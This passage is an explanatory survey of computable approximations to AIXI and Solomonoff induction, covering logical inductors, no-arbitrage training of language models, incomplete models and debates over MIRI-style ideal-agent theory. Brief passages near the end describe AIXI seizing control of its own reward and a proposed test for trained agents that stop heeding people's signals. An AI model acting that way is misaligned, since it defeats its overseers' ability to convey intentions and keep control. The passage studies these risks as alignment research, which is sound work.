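The proof shows how a predictor with low training loss can still predict badly in a particular world. Suppose a string is certain to appear in that world but has a probability of only one in a million under the mixture. If coin flips replace the predictor's next 10,000 forecasts after that string, each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only in the one case in a million where the string appears, so the total training loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. In the world where the string always appears, all 10,000 forecasts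 are coin flips. The exact mixture could lose only about 20 bits in total relative to a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million.

The extra error is only of order η on average over worlds drawn from the prior, because worlds where it is large rarely come up. If no world is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the error is of order log C + Cη. Li and Teng take this as a reason to generate extra training data for rare but important tasks. They also suggest that the gap between average and worst case helps explain how models can do well on benchmarks but fail badly in unusual situations.

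If the mixture contains all computable worlds and the predictor is computable, their condition can hold only for a limited time. If it held forever, the predictor's total error would be finite in every computable world, including the sequence constructed in Putnam's argument to defeat it at every step. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a stronger conclusion from Sterkenburg's work, that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties. This seems right for guarantees that cover every computable world forever, but it does not rule out bounds over a fixed horizon and a smaller class of worlds, which are what a trained network needs.

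### Oracles and algorithms that converge

Nobody has built a comparable system from reflective oracles. Some of these oracles are limit-computable, but Hutter points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that limit-computability has no direct practical use for AIXI because convergence is extremely slow. The reflective universal inductor limits how many queries a program can make, but its agents still need an oracle.

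Reflective oracles also have no obvious bounded counterpart. An agent with an oracle can look up the probability that a more sophisticated agent using the same oracle will take each action. A bounded agent can't do this for a cleverer one, because it would have to predict a long calculation with a short one. The same mismatch keeps Soares's time-limited predictor out of its own hypothesis class, and the theory of reflective oracles does not explain how to overcome it.

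In August 2026, Wyeth published *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, worked out with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter. A computable measure is a computable probability assignment that loses no probability as strings grow. A mixture of all computable measures would beat every computable predictor in the long run and never leave probability unassigned. Such a mixture is hard to compute because no program can decide which programs compute a measure. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that it was not even limit-computable.

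The algorithm avoids this problem by turning every program into a measure. It runs the program in stages and reads its outputs as ranges for the probabilities of strings. Suppose a program gives a range of 0.6 to 0.7 for the probability that the sequence starts with 0, and then 0.5 to 0.6 for the probability that it starts with 1. These probabilities would sum to at least 1.1, so the algorithm ignores the program's further output and assigns it a fixed measure that satisfies the earlier ranges. It also assigns such a measure, provisionally, to a program that has produced no new output. A program that computes a measure never gives inconsistent ranges, so the algorithm ends up with exactly that measure. Nobody can tell when the mixture is final, because a program that has produced no new output may just be slow.

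This gives limit-computable predictions, like Solomonoff's prior, and Wyeth argues that it is a reasonable alternative. For AIXI, it would remove the need to decide whether missing probability means death or ignorance. It does not replace a reflective oracle, because the mixture is not computable but contains only computable hypotheses, so a world that contains the predictor is still outside its class. Sterkenburg's objection about when to stop waiting also applies.

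### The cost of a logical inductor

A logical inductor is already computable, so the obstacle to using one is the amount of computation it needs. Garrabrant and colleagues give no definite running time for their algorithm, because the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries out prices. They call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

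The search for prices takes a lot of computation because the algorithm must check each set of prices it tries against every combination of true and false for the sentences in that day's trades. With 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ sets of prices and up to a million combinations to check for each. Whole cents will soon be too coarse, since the amount the firm may gain halves every day.

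A cleverer search could reduce this computation, but we still wouldn't know how long to wait for good prices. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how quickly the inductor computes each day's prices and how many days the prices take to converge, and leave the size of that trade-off as an open problem. They prove that, for every logical inductor, however efficient, no computable function bounds the waiting time. The auction behind bounded inductive rationality needs much less computation, but its guarantees also hold only in the limit.

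### Training a language model against bettors

Another approach keeps the bettors but drops the market algorithm. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) treats a language model's probability of answering "yes" as a price and looks for small sets of bets that make money whatever the facts are. Such bets exist, for example, when the model's probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1, or when it answers the same question differently in two formats.

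Limiting each set of bets to a fixed number of statements keeps the coherence check fast. Checking for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method does it in polynomial time.

Dragonevskiy also proves that ordinary training can produce such inconsistencies. Suppose one author always asserts a claim and another always denies it. The first writes 80% of the formal text, and the second writes 80% of the casual text. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in a casual one, so a trader can buy at 20 cents in the casual context and sell at 80 in the formal one. More data won't help, because the training objective never compares the two contexts.

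Before training anything, Dragonevskiy measured four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The plan was to abandon the project if the typical guaranteed profit within a single question format was below 0.05 per unit staked, and it was below that for all four models. A later analysis of the same data showed larger profits from bets across two formats, averaging 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest, so the project continued.

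The first training experiment added the best trader's profit to the training loss of Qwen2.5-1.5B. This nearly eliminated profits from negation, but two of the four runs collapsed. In those two, the probabilities were either all 0.5 or extreme and mutually consistent but unrelated to the truth. The next experiment therefore also penalized inaccurate probabilities on known facts. The table shows the remaining profit per unit staked, with ten runs for each kind of training.

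| Training | Statement and negation | Same question, two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and accuracy penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, accuracy penalty and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The trader accounts for all of the improvement across formats, and the accuracy penalty explains part of the improvement on negation. Accuracy on new factual questions was 85% with the trader and 83% with facts only. Eight of the ten runs avoided collapse. In another test, a small network learned to put 75% of its budget on sound bets, up from about 50%, without being told which bets were sound.

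The method was less reliable with the 7-billion-parameter model. One run in four collapsed, though four later runs with other settings did not. That model already gave probabilities near 0 or 1 to most questions before this training, so its low exploitability partly reflects overconfidence. Dragonevskiy says the method does not correct false beliefs that are consistent with each other, and has not tested it on free text.

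These bettors are far weaker than the traders in logical induction. Suppose a model always gives 5% to "this digit of π is a 7" and 95% to the negation. No bet on those two statements makes a sure profit, so these bettors can't exploit the model. A trader in a logical induction market could profit over many digits, because about 10% of them are 7s. Dragonevskiy's training enforces consistency among statements but has no counterpart to the way logical induction learns to assign good probabilities to statements before they are proved.

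### Models that leave things out

All these approximations still look for a hypothesis that predicts everything the agent will see. Wyeth notes in *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*, an August 2026 essay about scientific inquiry, that the truth may be too complex to hold in mind, and that any hypothesis we can consider would then be incomplete.

Vanessa Kosoy made such hypotheses precise. An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions that contains every average of its members. For example, the model "each even bit copies the bit before it" includes every distribution in which the copying happens, whatever the odd bits do. Such a model can be short and quick to check even if the process behind the odd bits is larger than the agent. Kosoy proved that for any list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts come to obey every model on the list that the true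 process obeys. This is a weaker form of convergence than a Bayesian achieves when its hypothesis class contains the truth. Kusum's theorem about reflective predictors and partial rules uses hypotheses of the same kind.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Diffractor, turns this into a theory of how to act. The agent values each policy by its lowest expected reward over the distributions in the set. Suppose it knows only the copying rule. It would buy a ticket that costs 90 cents and pays $1 if the next even bit matches, because the ticket gains 10 cents under every distribution. It would decline a ticket that costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the next odd bit is 1, because under some distribution that ticket always loses. A Bayesian who gave the odd bit a 50% chance of being 1 would buy both.

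An agent that plans for the worst case could drop a good plan halfway through, because the worst distribution before an observation may not be the worst one afterwards. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by keeping track of the reward each distribution would have given in the futures that the observation ruled out.

Using partial hypotheses is the most direct way to handle a world too big to model in full, since a hypothesis can be true without being complete. The search for hypotheses still takes a lot of computation, because an agent that considers every partial rule of up to l bits has about 2^l of them to consider, just as AIXItl has about 2^l programs.

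### Agents that count their own work

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a theory that counts the work of calculation, which the theory of AIXI leaves out. A system's grasp is the performance it can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed amount of outside information about the task. A system with little grasp can still succeed by doing a lot of work, which Sunehag calls grind. Grasp therefore distinguishes fast machines from slow ones that follow the same policy, as Soares's Heating Up game requires.

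The theory also explains why a bounded agent would store information. Sunehag defines work-reducing information as retained information that lowers the minimum work needed to get the same result. A chess endgame table is one example. Suppose the table takes a million units of work to build, and looking up a position takes 1 unit instead of the 1,000 that a search would take. The table saves work overall only after about 1,000 lookups, so an agent should build it only if it expects to need more than that.

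Sunehag's examples include a proof, reported by OpenAI in September 2026, that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a smooth external force, can break down in finite time. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens. Whether this was grind or grasp for human mathematicians depends on whether the proof gives them methods that make related problems easier, which can't be judged from the size of the computation.

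The answers depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. For example, a language model can have a very different grasp on its own than with a program that checks its drafts. An agent also has to use some of its computation to decide whether a table is worth building, so it cannot determine when to stop deliberating just by counting work.

### What each version loses first

| Bounded version | First property lost |
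|---|---|
| AIXItl | Access to good policies that have no short proof of their value |
| Monte Carlo AIXI | Universality, since it can learn only worlds that depend on recent history |
| Networks trained on program output | Dominance, since a tiny average error can be a huge one in a rare world |
| A reflective oracle's table, stopped early | Consistency, and with it the grain of truth |
| A logical inductor with a finite list of traders | Learning of patterns that no listed trader can exploit |
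| A language model trained against one-off bets | Learning from its record over many statements |
| Incomplete models | A forecast for everything, which they give up by design |
| Agents that count their work | A single ranking of agents, since one may do better on a small budget and another on a large one |

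## Is infinite computation a good starting point for a theory of real agents?

Every attempt to run these models has sacrificed some property that made the ideal attractive, which raises the question of whether researchers should have started from the ideal. Much of this work grew out of highly reliable agent design, a MIRI programme that aimed to describe how an ideal system should reason and make decisions, leaving efficiency for later. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

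### A computer the size of Jupiter

Soares made the case for MIRI's approach in 2015 with a thought experiment. Suppose you had a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and some robotic factories, and wanted it to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew what program to run on it, so a lack of computing power could not be the only obstacle. Soares distinguished problems that people can solve in principle but not in practice from problems they can't solve even in principle, and MIRI chose to work on the second kind.

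People can in principle solve the problem of answering questions about pictures, if an unbreakable box asks the questions and scores the answers. A version of AIXI limited to short programs could learn to give high-scoring answers. It never has to look inside a hypothesis, because the score is part of the hypothesis's output. The amount of diamond in the world is not part of that output, so a program meant to maximize diamond would have to find the carbon atoms inside its model of the world, and find them again after replacing that model with one based on protons and electrons.

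*Unbounded analysis*, an essay on the same method, explains how trying to write a program exposes confusion. Someone could write a formal-looking paper about a chess player that always picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", written as a Greek letter. Anyone who tried to program this player would get stuck on the function that computes ideal goodness. Assuming unlimited computing power lets us find this gap without also having to make the program fast.

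The essay also describes how assuming unlimited computing power can remove a problem's difficulty instead of solving it. For example, an agent may need to trust a successor more capable than itself. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly, but it would then have to be bigger than the successor, so this doesn't show how to trust something more capable.

Part of the argument is correct. Any program that runs on a real computer would also run on an unlimited one, so a problem that can't be solved on the unlimited machine can't be solved in practice either. But the argument is about what people know how to write, and training can produce a working program that nobody knows how to write. Soares answered that deep learning is a powerful tool for problems people already knew how to solve by brute force. Success at tasks with a score is therefore not evidence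 against the argument. A trained system that reliably pursued a goal in the world rather than its score would be evidence against it, if people still couldn't write such a program for the Jupiter-sized computer. Repeated failures to train such a system would be evidence for it.

In the discussion below the essay, Soares also predicted that a programmer from the future who knew how to build artificial general intelligence would be able to explain, step by step, how it forms its picture of the world. The alternative was a programmer who could say only that it was a big neural network trained for a long time. So far the second description fits better. *From AGI to ASI* lists hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs, among the recent products of AI systems, and large trained networks wrote them. Developers have built highly capable AI without the missing theory.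 This does not affect Soares's other premise, that building powerful systems without understanding them is dangerous.

### Did perfect chess come first?

MIRI's main historical example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a famous chess-playing "automaton" concealed a person. But part of his reasoning was that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of an arithmetic calculation, don't follow necessarily from one another.

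*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explained how a machine could play perfectly. It would consider every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, then work backwards to find the best first move. With about 30 legal moves per turn and games of 40 moves a side, there are about 10¹²⁰ sequences. A machine that examined a million of them per second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

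Shannon therefore proposed looking only a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula, in which a queen counts for 9, a rook for 5, a bishop or knight for 3 and a pawn for 1. In a small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the move that leads to +1.

Programmers later discovered a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Once the program has calculated that the first move guarantees +1, it can reject the second move after finding a single reply worth −7, whatever the other two replies are worth. If it scores the strongest replies first, it needs to score only five of the nine positions. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper.

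This history supports MIRI in one respect, because practical programs kept the structure of Shannon's ideal. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, early programmers preferred to examine only promising moves, but in the 1970s programs that searched more fully became stronger. Most programs today are closer to those that search more fully.

But practical programs also needed a formula for scoring positions, which an ideal player doesn't need. Perfect analysis classifies every position as won, drawn or lost, so, as Shannon noted, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. Being a queen ahead matters only to a player who can't see to the end of the game. Shannon took his scoring formula from the maxims of human players because the theory of perfect play couldn't supply it. *From AGI to ASI* likewise says that adding computing power to brute-force search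 fails even in chess, and that progress comes from better heuristics and better estimates of value.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) later removed search from play altogether. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, they trained a network on 15 billion examples to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would rate each legal move. By playing the move with the highest predicted rating, the network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. But Stockfish had to search for the equivalent of 24 years on one processor to produce the training data. In a tournament between programs, Stockfish was about 400 points stronger than the network. Another engine, Leela Chess Zero, scored 2858 with search and at most 2418 without it. Strong play therefore doesn't require search during the game, but the strongest programs in the test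 combined search with learned evaluation.

Chess was also an unusually favorable case, because Shannon started with exact rules, a definite goal and a board that does not contain the player. For sorting a list, the brute-force solution did not lead to the efficient one. With unlimited computing power, one can try every ordering until the list is sorted, but a list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. A standard method called merge sort needs fewer than 70 comparisons for the same list.

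MIRI's other examples include Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms of probability, but people had calculated odds and insurance premiums for centuries before the axioms existed. All the examples are successes, so they can't show how often the method works. A fairer test would choose a list of problems in advance and count how many of their practical solutions developed from an earlier solution in principle. Chess shows that this can happen, and that the practical solution can take another half century of work.

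### Do trained agents approach AIXI?

AIXI Labs gives a different reason to start from the ideal. It believes that agents that keep learning by reinforcement over long periods will converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. If so, AIXI theory would describe future systems even if nobody used it to design them.

The organization says this claim needs to be made more rigorous. It does not know how closely agents would approach AIXI, or how limits on computation and model size would affect their preference for simple hypotheses. Wyeth, one of its researchers, provisionally makes the more modest claim that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence. Textbook theories of reinforcement learning, for example, usually exclude traps by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake.

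The commenter who objected to AIXI Labs' way of modelling reward finds it plausible that theorists can define a sequence of agents that converges to AIXI. But the commenter sees little reason to believe that the systems developers actually train will converge to AIXI as those systems improve, because developers would abandon a training method that stopped conveying their intentions.

As a test, the commenter proposed looking for a sequence of agents that starts with systems like today's. Each agent would be better than the last at working out what people want, until one suddenly ignored people's signals as AIXI would. Finding such a sequence would support AIXI Labs. It would count against the convergence claim if agents trained on longer and longer tasks kept treating reward as evidence of what people want, even when they could seize control of the reward.

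AIXI Labs says it would study efficient algorithms with proven guarantees instead of infinite-computation models if such algorithms existed for sufficiently general environments. But it considers worst-case efficiency too strict a requirement, because AI succeeds by learning heuristics for problems that are intractable in the worst case. It thinks a safety theory based directly on efficient algorithms would basically require replacing deep learning.

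The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more hopeful. Its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, calls for guarantees that apply to agents that can run on real hardware, not just to Solomonoff inductors. One of its open questions is whether there is a prior that favors simple hypotheses but still lets an agent calculate the best plan in time polynomial in the length of the description. A prior that did this and also described how modern networks learn would remove AIXI Labs' main reason for tolerating uncomputable models.

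*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Hutter and Wyeth, says that modern AI progress has arguably not come mainly from the theory of AIXI. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for building an engine. The comparison is useful but generous to AIXI, because engineers can measure how far an engine falls short of the thermodynamic limit, while nobody can compute the equivalent gap between an agent and AIXI.

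### Does explaining generalization require universal induction?

Machine learning systems often do well on examples they have never seen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues that the only known fully general explanation of this comes from the theory behind Solomonoff's predictor.

They begin with a puzzle about a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and the puzzle is what it returns for 0. Most people would guess 0, but about 3 × 10²⁰ functions fit the data, and exactly one in 19 of them returns each possible value for 0. The data give a learner no reason to favor 0 unless it already prefers some functions to others. Past success can't justify that preference either, because predicting which kind of problem will come next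 is the same sort of problem.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a preference for hypotheses that are accessible, meaning that a short program can produce them using all the information the learner already has. That information might include installed software and the contents of the web. Their main theorem compares Solomonoff's predictor, given this information, with any rival:

loss of Solomonoff's predictor − loss of the rival ≤ I + a constant

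Here I is the amount of information about the data, in bits, that the rival's code contains and the learner could not already access. If a rival beats the predictor by 1,000 bits on next year's share prices, its code must already contain roughly 1,000 bits about those prices, because a small program cannot generate that information by itself.

This version partly answers Sterkenburg's objection that the choice of universal computer is arbitrary, because the learner can use any programming language it has access to. But it explains less about neural networks than the title suggests. The theorem shows that no realistic predictor can do much better than the ideal one. Explaining why a network generalizes would also require showing that the network does nearly as well as the ideal, and the theorem does not account for computing time.

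Ebtekar and colleagues call their evidence about networks preliminary. It includes a proof that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. It is unknown whether this preference extends to all short programs, or how practical training methods affect it. They suggest testing untrained architectures. Their case would be much stronger if untrained networks favored functions with short programs and the strength of that preference predicted which networks generalized best after training. It would be weaker if a narrower preference, such as one for smooth functions, predicted generalization equally well.

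### Limits as the substance of intelligence

Critics of this whole approach think that limited time and memory are what make intelligence necessary in the first place. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave this view a precise form in 1995 with the idea of bounded optimality. For a machine M and a set of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

argmax(p) V(p, M, E), over every program p that M can run

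where V is the expected value of what happens when M runs p in those environments. The definition ranks programs, not actions, so it counts the time a program spends thinking.

Suppose a car's computer has one second to decide whether to brake. Program A always decides correctly but takes ten seconds. Program B takes half a second and is right 90% of the time. B is better on this computer, while A is better on a computer 20 times faster. A theory of the perfect driver describes what A does, but B might work in a completely different way.

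Bounded optimality sets the right standard, but it is hard to use. Wyeth notes that a complete solution would be something like the best possible program for a given physical machine, and that even an approximate solution would seem to solve AI in practice. Like Orseau and Ring's equation for an agent inside its world, the definition ranks finished programs but doesn't describe what the best one contains. Russell and Subramanian also proposed a weaker standard, under which a program only has to match the best one when it runs on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. The case for bounded optimality would be stronger if it led to programs that beat those designed by approximating an ideal agent with unlimited computation.

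A commenter on Soares's essay showed how assuming unlimited computing power could mislead researchers. Soares had asked how an agent could keep pursuing diamonds after discovering that its true model of the world has no carbon atoms as basic objects. The commenter replied that only an agent with unlimited computing power would have a single true model. A real agent would switch between models at different levels of detail, and the problem would be to ensure that "carbon" refers to the same things in all of them. That is a different research problem, and ordinary machine learning might solve it along the way.

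Soares argued elsewhere in the discussion that better theory had replaced messy approximations before. The expert systems of the 1970s relied on improvised rules until Judea Pearl and others developed graphical models, which systematically represent probabilistic relationships between variables. Another commenter replied that graphical models displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that in most others, hand-written systems survived for decades until neural networks replaced them.

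Richard Ngo's 2018 essay *Realism about Rationality* questioned the deeper assumption that intelligence has a simple, precise theory. Momentum has such a theory. Evolutionary fitness is also a real and useful concept, but it depends on so many details that no simple formula predicts it. If intelligence is more like fitness, a perfect theory of ideal agents might explain little about any particular agent. A short theory that correctly predicted the behavior of several very different AI systems would be evidence against Ngo's doubts, while needing a separate explanation for each new kind of system would support them.

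Wyeth has conceded that the theory of AIXI can't directly address bounded reasoning, and also worries about creating a "theory of nothing". Every agent inside a universe with limited computation is also limited, so a theory of unlimited embedded agents may describe nothing that could exist. One could study what happens as computing power grows, but the result may depend on how it grows. An agent could eventually simulate everything around it if its power grew faster than its world's, but not if its rivals' power grew equally fast.

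Wyeth still thinks some problems have little to do with computing limits. Radiation that changes a robot's actions, for example, is a problem however fast the robot computes. This suggests judging the method one problem at a time. Models with unlimited computation are useful for studying problems that don't change as computing power grows, but they are poorly suited to studying when an agent should stop thinking, because that problem disappears when computation is unlimited.

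### What became of the programme

Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, published a review of highly reliable agent design in 2017. Dewey agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying and that mistakes in the design of advanced AI could be catastrophic. But Dewey gave only about a 20% chance that a mature theory of highly reliable agent design would significantly help build aligned AI, even if little other alignment research took place. Dewey lowered this to about 10% to account for alternative approaches, and considered the most promising one to be training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

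Dewey had found no case where a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The work also had few strong advocates among AI researchers. Dewey did not think poor communication fully explained this, because outside reviewers had generally described MIRI's papers accurately and still doubted that they would reduce risk.

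Dewey said that successful applications to real systems would be the most likely reason to become more optimistic. The closest to such an application since his review is the 2024 work by Cohen and colleagues, who used a theorem about ideal imitators to predict a weakness in a common training method and then found signs of it in a language model, but this is only one small experiment. Dewey's expectation that advanced AI might resemble the machine learning of 2017 has held up better, as training on human data is now central to building advanced AI.

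Clearer concepts can also be useful even if nobody applies them to a particular system. *Unbounded analysis* calls AIXI a watershed because its definition was exact, so when critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward, nobody could reply that the designers had meant something else.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, later felt that their alignment research had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to make it MIRI's focus. This is evidence that the problems were harder than they had hoped. It is weaker evidence against starting from unlimited computation, because they had not found a better starting point.

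Others still fund this kind of work. AIXI Labs has grants from AISI's Alignment Project and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, helped fund the paper by Ebtekar and colleagues and also supports Wyeth. AISI is funding research on AIXI even though, in its own agenda, it asks for guarantees that don't depend on such models. Supporting both approaches is reasonable when nobody knows which will work.

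Because its researchers expect that superintelligence may arrive soon, AIXI Labs plans more experiments and is hiring machine learning scientists. It is also more willing than MIRI was to publish openly, largely because it thinks there is too little time left for its theory to speed up AI development. One member now suspects that coordination between people matters even more than solving the technical problem, because it would make it possible to pause AI.

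Wyeth is moving from curiosity-driven theory to more direct safety research, partly because Wyeth's earlier view of the limitations of language models had generally failed to produce correct predictions.
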